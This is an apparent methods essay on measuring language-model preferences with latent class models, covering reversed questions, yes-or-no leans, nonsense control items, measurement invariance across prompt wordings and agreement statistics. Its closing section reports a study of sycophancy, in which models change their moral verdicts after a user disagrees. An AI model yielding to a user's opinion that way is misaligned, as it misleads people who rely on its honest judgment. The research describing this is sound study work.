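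Models can still differ over content after bias is removed, however. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how exciting or how concrete each word is. They divided the variation in ratings into what the models agreed on, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's particular view of each word, and noise. The particular views accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with a gender. Some of this may still come from how models use the scale. A model that uses the whole scale will differ from one that stays near the middle in a way that depends on the word, even if neither has an unusual view of it.

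### Reversing a choice between two options

In a forced choice, swapping the two options reverses the letter that expresses a given preference. Meyer and colleagues use this reversal for gambles, where the risky option should sometimes be A and sometimes B. A study with balanced order and labels is therefore already protected against a bias toward one letter. But a language model may also tend to name a particular option regardless of the question, perhaps because that option's description is longer or more vivid.

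Reversing the question separates this pull from preference. One version could ask which of two things the language model would rather keep, and the other which it would rather give up. Let sᵢ be the pull of option i. After averaging the log-odds over both orders,

keep: log-odds of naming i = (θᵢ − θⱼ) + (sᵢ − sⱼ)

give up: log-odds of naming i = −(θᵢ − θⱼ) + (sᵢ − sⱼ)

Suppose the language model names i 80% of the time when asked what to keep and 40% of the time when asked what to give up. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. The gap in utility is half their difference, 0.90, and the gap in pull is half their sum, 0.49. Without the pull, the model would name i 71% of the time when asked what to keep, instead of 80%. This assumes that the gap in utility is the same size under both questions, an assumption worth checking with several pairs of verbs.

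Yes-or-no questions need reversal even more, because many language models lean towards "no". *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate such lean in all the models it tested. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight language models about moral stories in six languages, using either "Was what Finn did wrong?" or "Was what Finn did right?" On average, support for a verdict was 22 percentage points lower when the question named that verdict than when it named the opposite one.

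Such a lean can look like a character trait. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored each action from −3 to 3 by how much closer it would bring the room to normal, and "yes" was correct if the score was above zero. Most models answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted, which looks like caution.

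The team then put the question to 16 models in reversed form, for example "Is using the tool a mistake?", so that "no" meant acting. They measured caution by the score at which a model's fitted rate of choosing to act reaches 50%. A preference for the word "no" raises this threshold in the plain question and lowers it in the reversed one:

plain threshold = τ + b

reversed threshold = τ − b

Here τ is the real threshold and b is the preference for "no". In four of the 16 models, b was between 3 and 4 while τ was within one unit of zero, so their apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "no". The other 12 stayed cautious after the correction. A "cautious" class in a latent class study could therefore reflect either real caution or a preference for "no".

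### When the language model misreads the reversal

A failed reversal is not always a bias. A language model might overlook the reversal and answer the item as if it were a forward one. If this happens with a share q of the reversed items, their mean becomes 2(1 − q)m + (2q − 1)θᵢ + bᵢ, and the covariance with the forward mean becomes

σ_b² + (2q − 1)σ_θ²

When q exceeds one half, this is positive even if there is no bias. When q is 1, the forward and reversed means are equal, so the method puts the trait at the midpoint and counts the real trait as bias.

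In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) found both kinds of failure. They gave language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and asked them to answer 68 survey items, 13 of them reversed, as those employees would. Some were *decision models*, which return a probability for each possible answer and write no text. One of these, Solar Decide Flash, showed a general tendency to agree, exceeding people's agreement by 3.4 standard deviations on forward items and 3.7 on reversed ones. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed slightly less than people with forward items but 6.2 standard deviations more with reversed ones. It gave "I usually resist new ideas" an average of 3.86 out of 5, compared with 1.86 for people, as if the statement described openness to new ideas.

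Meyer and colleagues checked whether negation caused their results by using only reversed items without words such as "not", and the correlations barely changed. However, a language model could still misread a reversed item such as "I usually resist new ideas", which contains no such word. The direction of the bias is better evidence against misreading, because it was fairly stable within each model across the questionnaire. Misreading would make the apparent bias follow the trait, so an agreeable and calm model would seem biased upwards on agreeableness and downwards on neuroticism.

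Negative questions create a different problem, because "yes" becomes ambiguous. A reply to "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" can begin with "yes" and go on to say either that it was wrong or that it wasn't. Huang and colleagues read each reply once by its opening word and once by the whole sentence. The two readings conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. The moral judgments in the whole sentences were still almost the same as those in free-form replies, with a median correlation of 0.94, so the language models had mostly kept their judgments and changed how they used "yes". Using letters for complete statements, such as A for "it was wrong" and B for "it was right", avoided the problem.

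Reversed questions in a choice study should therefore use opposites, such as "keep" and "give up", and let each letter stand for a complete option. The researcher should also test whether the language model can follow a reversal when the answer is known. Dong and colleagues' tool questions, which cross two tools with two situations, suggest a way to do this. The choice could be between a humidifier and a dehumidifier, first for a very dry room and then for a dangerously damp one. The right answer flips while the options stay the same, without any negation. If a class fails this test, its answers to reversed preference questions are weak evidence of its preferences.

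### Questionnaires about nothing

In 2017 Andrew Maul, a specialist in psychological measurement, ran three experiments in which he gave people questionnaires he had designed to be meaningless. Arias et al. (2020) describe the experiments and repeat part of the work in *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*. Maul first took a well-known questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the invented word "gavagai", as in "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". In the second experiment the items were scrambled placeholder Latin, and in the third they were blank except for a number.

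| Items | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|
| "Gavagai" in place of "intelligence" | 0.91 |
| Placeholder Latin | 0.96 |
| Blank | 0.96 |

For a questionnaire with eight items, an alpha of 0.96 implies an average correlation of 0.75 between items. The gavagai scores also correlated at 0.41 with scores on the original questionnaire. Maul concluded that researchers should expect such favourable statistics from survey data by default, and not count them as evidence that a questionnaire measures something.

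Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, replied that the questionnaires may have measured something. Respondents want to cooperate, so each may have given "gavagai" a meaning of their own and answered consistently. Someone who took it to mean a personality trait would be reporting a real belief about whether that trait can change. They also pointed out that Maul's items were nearly interchangeable. Anyone who answers the same question eight times will look consistent, even if the first answer was random. They would have been much more surprised if a random collection of real items on different subjects had given the same result.

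Arias et al. tested the first suggestion by giving 610 people the gavagai questionnaire, then asking what, if anything, they took the word to mean. About 81% had given it a meaning. Among those who read it as "intelligence", alpha was 0.97 and scores correlated at 0.94 with the real intelligence questionnaire. Among the 19% who gave it no meaning, alpha was 0.55 and the correlation was 0.21. So the reply was largely right about "gavagai". It is less convincing for the blank items, because it is hard to see what meaning anyone could give them, although a person can still repeat an arbitrary first answer.

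### Three classes from seven invented adjectives

The second experiment by Arias et al. bears directly on latent classes. They asked 548 people to rate how accurately seven invented adjectives, including "cethonit", "wirington" and "ormourse", described them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). A model with a single continuous trait fitted the answers almost perfectly, and much better than it fitted answers about seven real adjectives for extraversion. From this result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the invented adjectives measured a new personality trait.

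A latent class model fitted better still. BIC, for which lower is better, was 8,749 for the single trait and 7,701 for three classes, and a fourth class made it worse. The average answers suggested three styles of responding:

| Class share | Typical answers |
|---|---|
| 50.9% | Spread over much of the scale |
| 40.7% | Close to 1, "very inaccurate" |
| 8.4% | Close to 3, the midpoint |

The classes were also very distinct, because the model could assign most people to one of them with high confidence. For the real adjectives, by contrast, a single trait fit better than the best class model, with a BIC of 10,063 compared with 10,464. The classes in that model were just high, medium and low extraversion.

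Answers to nonsense items can therefore produce clear latent classes that the usual criteria support. The classes may not be pure response styles, since "very inaccurate" is a sensible answer from someone who has never heard of "cethonit". The largest class also did not answer at random, because it chose 2 far more often than 5, and random answers would have used all five numbers about equally. Even so, it would be a mistake to read the classes as groups of people with different personalities.

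The experiment also included seven real statements chosen to be unrelated to one another, much as Rhemtulla and colleagues had proposed. These showed no common structure, so response styles do not dominate every questionnaire. Response styles seem to matter most when the content gives respondents little basis for an answer.

A person carries a response style from one item to the next. If a language model's answers to nonsense items form latent classes, those classes must come from the prompts or, when the items are all asked in a single long conversation, from the model's own earlier answers.

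### Nonsense items for an AI system

There are several ways to remove the content from a choice or to fix the right answer, and each detects different artifacts. A good study would include at least these:

| Control item | Example | Expected if the classes are about content | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | "You receive a pet parrot" as both A and B | All classes favour each position and label equally | One class picks the first option or "A" more often |
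| Invented words | "You receive a cethonit" or "You receive a wirington" | No stable ranking, and similar answers in all classes | Classes differ in the positions or labels they favour |
| Easy facts | Which city has more people, Tokyo or Oslo? | All classes give the same, correct ranking | One class errs when the order, label or question changes |

Pairs of identical options are the cleanest test of position and label effects, because no preference between the options is possible. If β is the position effect and λ is the label effect, the log-odds of choosing the first option are β + λ when it is labelled A and β − λ when it is labelled B. If the language model picks the first option 77% of the time when it is labelled A and 60% when it is labelled B, β is about 0.8 and λ is about 0.4. The researcher can measure both effects for every prompt version without knowing any utilities. The pairs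 should include good, neutral and bad outcomes, since a language model may favour the first of two good options and the second of two bad ones.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses this control for language models that compare two texts. Each configuration gets 40 calls with two empty texts, 40 with two texts that contain only spaces, and 40 with two identical real texts, and the judge may declare a tie. Swapping two identical texts changes nothing, so the study counts the two "orders" as repeated calls, not separate conditions. The same applies to choices between identical options, where only the labels can change.

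Invented words look more like ordinary options, but they can still carry meaning. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five language models an Italian word and asked which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. People share some intuitions about such words, and a simple program that compares letter sequences agreed with individual people 66% of the time. The language models agreed with people 49% to 59% of the time. Only one of the ten combinations of model and prompt was significantly above chance, which is encouraging for anyone who needs words without meaning.

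However, a language model reads text in tokens, and a token within an invented word can carry meaning. GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", and "etta" is an Italian ending for small things. It splits "silargloipe" into four pieces with no obvious meaning. The researcher should check how the tokenizer splits each candidate and drop words with recognizable parts. Both options should also use the same sentence frame, because "You receive a cethonit" probably sounds better than "You lose a wirington" whichever invented words are used.

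Unlike nonsense items, factual questions have a known order, so there should be only one ranking to find. The questions need to be easy, because several classes on hard ones could reflect different mistaken beliefs. Chawla and colleagues found several classes in some language models even for city populations. A persona could also give wrong answers on purpose, for example if an opening asks for a character who lies. Errors point to an artifact if they depend on position or labels, but not if they follow the content in every prompt version.

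### How many control items to include

The number of answers needed depends on how small a difference between classes the study must detect. If one class picks the first of two identical options 60% of the time and another picks it 40% of the time, the study needs about 95 independent answers per class to detect the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level. If the rates are 55% and 45%, it needs about 390 per class.

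Answers from the same opening are not independent, though. With n answers per unit and a correlation of r between them, the required number of answers is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)r. If each opening gets ten control questions and r is 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the second case needs about 740 answers from 74 openings in each class. When prompt versions are the units, each class may have only a few, and making more calls can't compensate for that.

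Showing that the nonsense items have no classes of their own takes more data than comparing averages. The fairest design is a copy of the main study that replaces each option with an invented word and keeps everything else the same, including the pairs, orders, labels, wordings and openings. Each unit then has twenty nonsense questions to compare with its twenty main ones. If the researcher can ask only five nonsense questions per unit, they can draw five main questions at random, fit the class model to those alone and check whether the main classes still appear. If they don't, failing to find classes in the nonsense items doesn't show that there are none.

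The natural target is to reverse half of the questions, because forward and reversed answers then carry equal weight. Meyer and colleagues show that a set of mainly forward or mainly reversed questions can produce almost any profile the researcher wants. In a choice study, the simplest way to reverse half is to ask every pair both ways.

Researchers should scatter the controls among the main questions, in separate calls where possible. The invented words and the pairs are samples, as paraphrases are, so using twenty or thirty different words is better than repeating two words many times.

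### Comparing the two sets of classes

Once the data are in, the researcher can compare the classes on the main items with those on the nonsense items:

1. Fit the class model to the main items alone and record each unit's class membership.
2. Fit it to the nonsense items alone, with the same search over the number of classes.
3. Check whether units that share a class in one analysis also share a class in the other.
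4. Refit the main items with position and label effects that can differ between units, using the nonsense items to help estimate those effects, and see which classes remain.

Suppose the main analysis of 400 openings finds two classes of 200. Both rank the options the same way, but the decisive class follows the ranking closely and the hesitant class often departs from it. Analysing the nonsense items also gives two classes, one that nearly always picks the first option and one that has no preferred position. If the first-option class contains 150 of the hesitant openings and 50 of the decisive ones, position has probably caused much of the hesitation, and step 4 should shrink or remove the difference between the main classes. If it contains 104 and 97, the position effect is real but has little to do with the main classes.

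Overlap alone does not prove that the main classes are artifacts, because an opening can change both a language model's preferences and its habits. An opening about a reckless gambler, for example, might make the model prefer risky options and also choose the first letter more readily. Two classes that still have opposite rankings after the correction in step 4 have passed the test, even if they also differ on nonsense items.

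If the nonsense items produce no classes, position, labels and format are less likely to explain the classes found on real items. But nonsense items cannot detect artifacts that come from the real options. For example, invented words of equal length cannot reveal a class that favours long descriptions, so this control does not replace paired lengths or reversed questions.

### Refusals and invented meanings

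A language model may reply that both options are the same or that it does not know the word. These are good answers, but they reduce the usable data, perhaps unevenly. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the Italian model Minerva gave usable answers in only 70–86% of trials, depending on the experiment and prompt. The team therefore repeated the analysis on the items that all five models had answered and found the same general pattern.

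In a latent class study, uneven refusals can hide an artifact or create one. If one class refuses most nonsense questions and answers only when the first option has the label A, its remaining answers will suggest a strong preference for "A" that may not exist elsewhere. Researchers should therefore compare refusal rates across classes. This is another reason to keep refusals as a separate outcome, as *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* does with invalid replies. A much higher refusal rate in one class may reflect more careful responding, which is not a different ranking of the options.

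Invented meanings are a bigger problem because they turn a nonsense item into a real one. A model might take "cethonit" to mean a medicine under one opening and a weapon under another, much as some people read "gavagai" as intelligence and others as personality. The nonsense items would then produce two classes that reflect content, and it would be a mistake to count those classes as evidence of an artifact.

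Researchers can use a new set of invented words to distinguish a habit of picking the first option or the label A from an interpretation of particular words. The habit should carry over to the new words, but a preference for "cethonit" over "wirington" cannot. To test this, researchers can assign units to classes using half of the words and check whether those classes predict the position or label chosen for the other half. They can also change the order and labels within the first half. Continuing to choose the same word suggests an interpretation, while continuing to choose the same position or label suggests an artifact.

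It also helps to ask the model what the word meant, as Arias et al. did, but in a separate call with the same opening, so that the question cannot affect the choice. The model may invent its explanation during that call, so the explanation is weaker evidence than the choices. Repeating each question shows how stable the choices are. Chen and colleagues asked each question three times, and the models gave the same answer every time on 16% to 60% of items, depending on the model and prompt. Coin flips would do so on 25%. Some of the models' choices between invented words were hardly more stable than chance, but others were stable enough that a researcher should check whether a meaning, a token cue or a favourite position explains them.

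## Testing whether classes hold across prompt versions and follow content

Suppose researchers ask a language model 12 questions about hospital policy after each of many openings and find two latent classes. In the patient class, the model mostly picks the options that benefit patients, and in the budget class, it mostly picks the options that save money. If these classes reflect preferences about content, the model in the patient class should favour the same options whether the prompt is worded "Which would you prefer?" or "Pick the option you like more", and whichever option comes first.

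*Measurement invariance* is the formal version of this condition. For an answer Y, a class C and a prompt version X,

P(Y | C, X) = P(Y | C).

If invariance holds, the prompt version doesn't help predict the answer once we know the class. The version may still affect which class an opening falls into, so one wording can produce more patient-class openings than another without violating invariance.

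Y has to record which option the language model picked, not which letter. Otherwise a model with a perfectly stable preference would fail the test when the researcher swapped the labels. The test also needs units that can fall into either class under every prompt version, such as openings or conversations. If each version is a single unit, it belongs to only one class, and the researcher can't compare the two classes under the same version.

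### Same number, same profiles, same shares

The usual procedure comes from research on groups of people. Masyn (2018), in *Measurement invariance in multiple-group latent class analysis and latent transition analysis*, applies it to male and female students who answered six questions about delinquent behavior. Adapted to prompt versions, it has three steps:

1. Fit a latent class model separately in each version, and check that the number of classes and their general pattern are the same.
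2. Fit all versions together, once with a separate profile for each class in each version and once with a single profile per class, and compare the fit.
3. If the profiles are equal, test whether the class shares are equal too.

Finding the same number of classes is not enough for step 1. *Advancing a cross-cultural understanding of teacher perceptions of school climate* found four classes of teachers in each of the United States, Finland and Shanghai. But 25% of the Finnish teachers were in a class with negative views of discipline that had no counterpart in the other two places. A class with positive views of participation existed in the United States and Shanghai but not in Finland.

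Step 1 can expose some artifacts immediately. For example, a language model that always picks the first option produces two opposite classes when the researcher pools the two option orders, but only one class per order when the researcher fits them separately.

This only works if the researcher treats order as part of the prompt version. Suppose a study tests invariance across two wordings, and half of the conversations under each wording list the options alphabetically and half in reverse. The model that always picks the first option produces the same two classes, with the same profiles and shares, under both wordings. It passes all three steps because the artifact is equally strong in both. X should therefore include every feature of the format that varies between units.

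### The likelihood-ratio test

Take two classes, 12 two-option questions and four prompt versions, such as two wordings crossed with two orders. With free profiles, there are 2 × 12 × 4 = 96 answer probabilities to estimate. With equal profiles, there are 2 × 12 = 24. The test statistic is

G² = 2(L_free − L_equal),

where L is the log-likelihood of each fitted model. If the profiles really are equal, G² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 96 − 24 = 72 degrees of freedom. It then averages 72 and exceeds 93 in 5% of samples.

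Both models let the class shares differ between versions. The test for equal shares compares a model with four free shares to a model with one, so it has 3 degrees of freedom and a 5% cutoff of 7.8.

If the profiles consist of utilities instead of free probabilities, the test has fewer parameters. Suppose the 12 questions pair up six options. Each class then has five free utilities, because only the differences between utilities matter, and the test compares 40 parameters with 10. With 30 degrees of freedom, this test will usually detect a change in the ranking more easily, but it depends on the Bradley–Terry formula being right.

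The chi-squared approximation also assumes that each version uses different openings and that every class has enough answers. With 400 openings per version, a class with a 10% share has only about 40 openings for estimating each probability. Masyn cites evidence that a bootstrap version of the test is a better choice. It works like the earlier test of the gain from extra classes, but simulates data from the fitted equal-profile model.

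The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalizes extra parameters less heavily than BIC, so it can lead to a different conclusion from the same data. With 1,600 openings in total, AIC selects free profiles once G² exceeds 144, but BIC does so only above 531.

*Health and disability* is a real example of fit criteria disagreeing about invariance. It sorted people with mental and physical health conditions into five classes by their answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire, and tested whether the class profiles were equal across diagnostic groups. Its published fit scores imply a G² of about 395 for the 180 extra parameters needed to let the profiles differ. This is above the chi-squared cutoff of about 212, so that test would reject equal profiles. AIC was also better for free profiles, but BIC was much better for equal ones, which the study adopted. A statement that invariance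 "held" is therefore hard to interpret without the criterion used and the size of the largest differences.

### Direct effects and partial invariance

A *direct effect* is an influence of the prompt version on an answer that does not pass through class membership. For question j, class k and version v, a simple model is

log-odds of picking option i = aⱼₖ + dⱼᵥ

Here aⱼₖ is the class's preference and dⱼᵥ is the direct effect. Suppose the patient class picks i 80% of the time under one wording and the budget class picks it 20% of the time. If another wording has a direct effect of 0.81 in favour of i, the rates become 90% and 36%.

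This direct effect is *uniform*, because the shift in log-odds is the same in both classes. A *non-uniform* effect differs between classes, as when a wording changes only the budget class. The 72 degrees of freedom divide equally between the two kinds:

| Model | Answer parameters | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Equal profiles | 24 | |
| Uniform direct effects on all questions | 60 | 36 |
| Free profiles | 96 | 36 |

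A position effect is a direct effect whose size β is the same for every question and whose sign depends on which option comes first. The researcher should include position and label effects in the model before running the other tests. Otherwise, a known artifact can make a test fail, and the failure will not show whether anything else is wrong.

Researchers can find other direct effects by computing the *bivariate residual* of each question. They tabulate the answers by version, compare the observed counts n with the counts μ that the equal-profile model predicts, and add up (n − μ)²/μ over the cells. Suppose the equal-profile model predicts that the AI will pick i in 120 of 200 openings under each of two wordings, but the real counts are 135 and 105. The residual is 9.4. Researchers usually compare it with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% cutoff is 3.8, although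 the residual's exact distribution is unknown.

Vermunt and Magidson (2021), in *How to perform three-step latent class analysis*, recommend first choosing the number of classes without any outside variables, then adding these variables one at a time and checking the residuals, and finally fitting a model with all the direct effects found. When the outside variable is the prompt version, the first step pools answers across versions and can turn a strong artifact into a class. It is safer to choose the number of classes within each version, as in Masyn's procedure.

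If only some questions have direct effects, the classes have *partial invariance*. The model lets those questions differ between versions and keeps the others equal. *Identifying affective personality profiles* compared men and women, first pairing each male profile with the most similar female one. Its procedure then relaxes one equality at a time until the remaining ones fit the data.

Researchers have not agreed on how many questions must stay equal. If 10 of the 12 do, a researcher can reasonably say that the same class exists in every version. If three do, only those three link the classes across versions, and calling the classes the same is largely the researcher's decision.

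A researcher who keeps relaxing equalities will eventually get a model that fits, so they should collect new answers and check that the same questions have direct effects there. Vermunt and Magidson prefer to keep the affected questions, because latent class studies usually have few questions. In a study of language models, new questions are easy to write, so it is often better to rewrite the affected ones and repeat the test.

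### The cost of ignoring direct effects

Suppose a new wording makes option i more attractive in three of the 12 questions, and picking i is typical of the patient class. Some openings from the budget class will now look more like the patient class. A model that assumes equal profiles across wordings will assign them to the patient class, so the wording will appear to have changed the class shares even if no opening has changed class.

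Janssen, van Laar and colleagues (2018), in *The detection and modeling of direct effects in latent class analysis*, measured the size of this error in simulated data with three classes, six yes-or-no questions and one outside variable. The variable had two values, which correspond to two prompt versions, and its true effects on class membership were −1 and 1 in log-odds. The table below gives the average error in the estimates of these effects when the model ignored uniform direct effects, and the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

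| Direct effects in the data | Average error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One of size 0.4 | 0.03 | 94% |
| Three of size 0.4 | 0.15 | 82% |
| One of size 0.7 | 0.06 | 92% |
| Three of size 0.7 | 0.28 | 64% |

Including the direct effects reduced the error to 0.01 and restored coverage to 95%. Ignoring them did more harm when the sample was small and the classes were hard to tell apart. Under those conditions, the average error reached 0.46 with three strong effects. When the direct effects occurred in only one class, the average error was at most 0.05 in the models that estimate class membership jointly with the answers.

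Estimates from real data can also change a lot when a model ignores direct effects. Vermunt and Magidson reanalyzed a political survey in which age had direct effects on answers to two of five questions. In the model that allowed for these effects, the log-odds of belonging to the group with high "system involvement" were 0.81 higher for people aged 58 to 91 than for those aged 18 to 34. In the model that ignored them, the difference was 0.05.

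Small studies often miss direct effects. Averaged over Janssen and colleagues' sample sizes of 500 to 4,000, the bivariate residual correctly identified a single uniform effect of 0.4 in 62% of samples and one of 0.7 in 89%. Finding every affected question was much harder. With three strong effects, the largest samples and clear classes, the three largest residuals belonged to the three affected questions in at most a third of samples. The Wald test, which divides each estimated effect by its standard error, could find all three every time there, but only 1% of the time in the least favourable conditions. Researchers who find no direct effects should therefore simulate some of a plausible size and report how often their test would have found them.

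### Changed profiles and changed shares

The possible results call for different conclusions:

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers of classes | An artifact creates or hides a class in some versions, or a version has too little data | Add artifact terms and repeat the search with equal sample sizes |
| Most questions have different profiles | The class is not the same thing in each version | Describe the classes separately for each version |
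| A few questions have different profiles | The wording changes how the language model answers those questions | Test partial invariance on new data |
| Equal profiles, different shares | The prompt selects between real alternatives, or the format determines membership | Test what predicts membership |
| Equal profiles and shares | The tested versions make little difference | Look for artifacts that all versions share |

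A class's name is only reliable if its profile stays the same across prompt versions. If the patient class favours cheap drugs under one wording and expensive ones under another, "patient class" doesn't describe a single preference, and a statement such as "40% of openings belong to the patient class" has no clear meaning when it covers both wordings.

Equal profiles with different shares are harder to interpret. Suppose 70% of openings belong to the patient class under the first wording and 45% under the second. The two halves of the following table both have these overall shares, if half of the openings describe a patient and half describe the hospital's finances:

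| | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Content matters** | | |
| Opening about a patient | 90% | 70% |
| Opening about finances | 50% | 20% |
| **Content does not matter** | | |
| Opening about a patient | 70% | 45% |
| Opening about finances | 70% | 45% |

In the top half, the opening's subject strongly affects membership under both wordings, and the wording also changes how often each of the two alternatives occurs. In the bottom half, only the wording affects membership. Those classes could still be real alternatives, because a formal wording might elicit a different character from a casual one, but these data give no reason to prefer that explanation to an artifact.

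### Predicting class membership

The same comparison works with many features at once. The researcher predicts class membership first from format alone (order, labels, wording, length and output format), then from the content of the opening alone, and finally from both. The researcher then measures how much each set of features improves the prediction when added to the other.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, use a suitable formula for a different prediction problem. Adapted to class membership, it is

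gain from content = 1 − error(format and content) / error(format alone),

where "error" is the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual membership in held-out data. A gain of 0 means that content adds nothing, and a gain of 1 means that it removes all the remaining error. In the top half of the table above, with equal numbers of openings under each wording, content adds 22% to a prediction from format, while format adds 8% to a prediction from content. In the bottom half, content adds nothing and format adds 6%.

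The researcher should hold out whole openings to test whether classes follow content, and whole prompt versions to test whether a feature of the format has a general effect. If they hold out random answers instead, a flexible prediction method could memorize that a certain opening belongs to the patient class, then predict its membership under another wording without learning anything about content.

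Errors in assigning openings to classes can also look like an effect of format. Suppose 70% of openings belong to the patient class under both wordings. If 95% of assignments are right under the first wording and 75% under the second, the apparent shares are 68% and 60%. Vermunt and Magidson show that when versions have direct effects, the correction for misclassification must also differ between versions. In their constructed example, using the same correction for every version put the estimated effects on membership off by about 30%.

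### Matching classes and measuring agreement

Individual openings may change class even if the class shares are equal across wordings. Half of the openings could belong to the patient class under each of two wordings, even though every opening switches class between them. To detect such changes, the researcher has to run the same openings under several versions and compare each opening's class.

Class numbers are arbitrary, so the patient class may be class 1 in one fit and class 2 in another. Comparing the numbers would then show almost complete disagreement. The same mistake can invalidate the likelihood-ratio test if the software sets the patient class in one version equal to the budget class in another.

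Matching classes by their profiles solves this. Two classes can be matched in two ways, three in six and four in 24, so a computer can try every matching and keep the one with the smallest total difference in log-odds. Choosing the matching that maximizes agreement in membership would be circular. With two classes, one matching always gives at least 50% agreement, even if membership is random.

Raw agreement is misleading when one class is large. If 90% of openings belong to the same class under both versions, random assignment agrees 82% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

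κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With shares of 70% and 30% in both versions, chance agreement is 58%. If the observed agreement is 88%, κ is 0.71.

Misclassification lowers agreement even when no opening changes class. If each assignment is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, two assignments of the same opening agree only 82% of the time. The agreement between two runs of one version, each with new calls, is therefore a useful benchmark. If two wordings agree about as well as two runs of one wording, there is no sign that the wording moves openings between classes.

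Running the same openings under every prompt version is like surveying the same people in several different years. Masyn extends the invariance tests to *latent transition analysis*, a model for such surveys that estimates how often people move from one class to another. A researcher can use it to estimate how many openings change class between versions while allowing for misclassification.

### Predicting choices under new wordings and on new questions

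Classes that describe lasting preferences should predict choices that played no part in finding them. For new wordings, the procedure is:

1. Fit the classes using all wordings except one.
2. Calculate each opening's probability of belonging to each class from its answers under those wordings.
3. Predict its answers under the remaining wording.
4. Repeat until each wording has served as the test.

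If an opening has a 92% probability of belonging to the patient class, and the probability of option i is 90% in that class and 20% in the other, the predicted probability of i is 0.92 × 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.2, or about 84%. The researcher scores such predictions with the log-likelihood and compares them with two benchmarks. The first is the single-preference model with the same artifact terms, fitted to the same wordings. The second is a class model fitted to different openings under the test wording, which shows how well classes can predict choices for that wording. The transferred classes generalize well if they achieve most of the second model's improvement over the first.

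Reversing the question is an especially informative test. If the classes were found by asking what to keep, then asking what to give up should make an opening from the patient class name the options that the budget class favours. A tendency to name vivid options or repeat a letter would not predict this switch.

Predicting answers to new questions takes another step if the questions involve new options, because the classes have no utilities for those options yet. The researcher can divide the openings in half, estimate the class profiles for all questions from one half, and assign the other half to classes using only the old questions. The researcher then checks whether those assignments predict the second half's answers to the new questions. Ideally, the new questions cover a different subject, such as school budgets instead of hospital budgets. Success there would be stronger evidence of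 a general concern for money than success on more hospital questions.

A model in which openings differ continuously could predict new questions equally well, so the researcher should put that rival through the same test.

### Large samples and repeated calls

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. If a class picks an option 50% of the time under one wording and 51% under another, 100,000 independent answers per wording give a p-value below 0.00001. Tsaousis, Sideridis and AlGhamdi (2020), in *Measurement Invariance and Differential Item Functioning Across Gender*, studied 6,260 students who took a Saudi university admission test and found direct effects of gender on several questions in every part of the test, but most were negligible in size. When researchers read token probabilities from an open model, each call has no sampling error, and practically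 every change of wording has some effect.

It is better to ask whether the difference affects the conclusion. *Evaluating Measurement Invariance in Categorical Data Latent Variable Models with the EPC-Interest* (Oberski, Vermunt and Moors, 2015) extended a statistic for this purpose, the EPC-interest, from continuous to categorical data, such as choices between options. It estimates how much the result of interest would change if the model allowed a given violation of invariance. In a choice study, the results might be the top option in each class, the class shares and the number of openings that change class. Refitting the model with the direct effect and comparing these results gives much the same information.

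Repeated calls make the problem worse because they add answers without adding units. Repeats at temperature 0 are not independent evidence either. *GYROval* cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 on a large open model gave 80 different completions, because the computation varied slightly with the other requests being processed. It also reports that common corrections for grouped data need about 50 groups, and that with 11 to 20 groups, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% finds false differences 8% to 12% of the time.

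When the same openings appear under every version, the four sets of answers are related, so the ordinary chi-squared test does not apply. *Two-stage multilevel latent class analysis with covariates* (Bakk, Di Mari and colleagues, 2022) covers models for grouped observations of this kind, including cases with direct effects. A simpler check is to shuffle the version names within each opening, keeping each set of 12 answers together, refit both models and repeat this several hundred times. If the versions have no effect, the real G² should be similar to the G² values from the shuffled data. This check cannot distinguish changed profiles from changed shares, because either change makes the real data differ from the shuffled data.

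### When the result depends on the scale

Researchers can compare profiles in percentage points or in log-odds, and the choice can reverse the conclusion. Huang and Cai give an example in their study of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to yield to a user's opinion.

In one study, researchers showed language models short moral accounts, wrote the model's first verdict for it ("wrong" or "acceptable"), and then had the user disagree. For each of 240 accounts, they measured how much more likely the model was to change its verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral remark. The 240 effects form what they call an *item map*, much as the choice probabilities in a latent class form its profile. They made one map for each order of the two possible answers and calculated a reliability coefficient from the correlation between the maps, where 1 means that they agree perfectly.

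For OLMo-3 7B Instruct, this reliability was −0.01 on the probability scale and 0.71 in log-odds. From the same data, a researcher using probabilities would have concluded that the map depended entirely on answer order, while one using log-odds would have found a moderately stable pattern.

This happens because, as with position effects, the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when that probability starts near 0% or 100%. Even after a neutral remark, OLMo-3 7B Instruct's verdict on many accounts depended heavily on the order of the answers, so the accounts whose probabilities could change much differed between orders. The answers without disagreement explained 90% of the map when it was measured in probabilities but only 21% when it was measured in log-odds.

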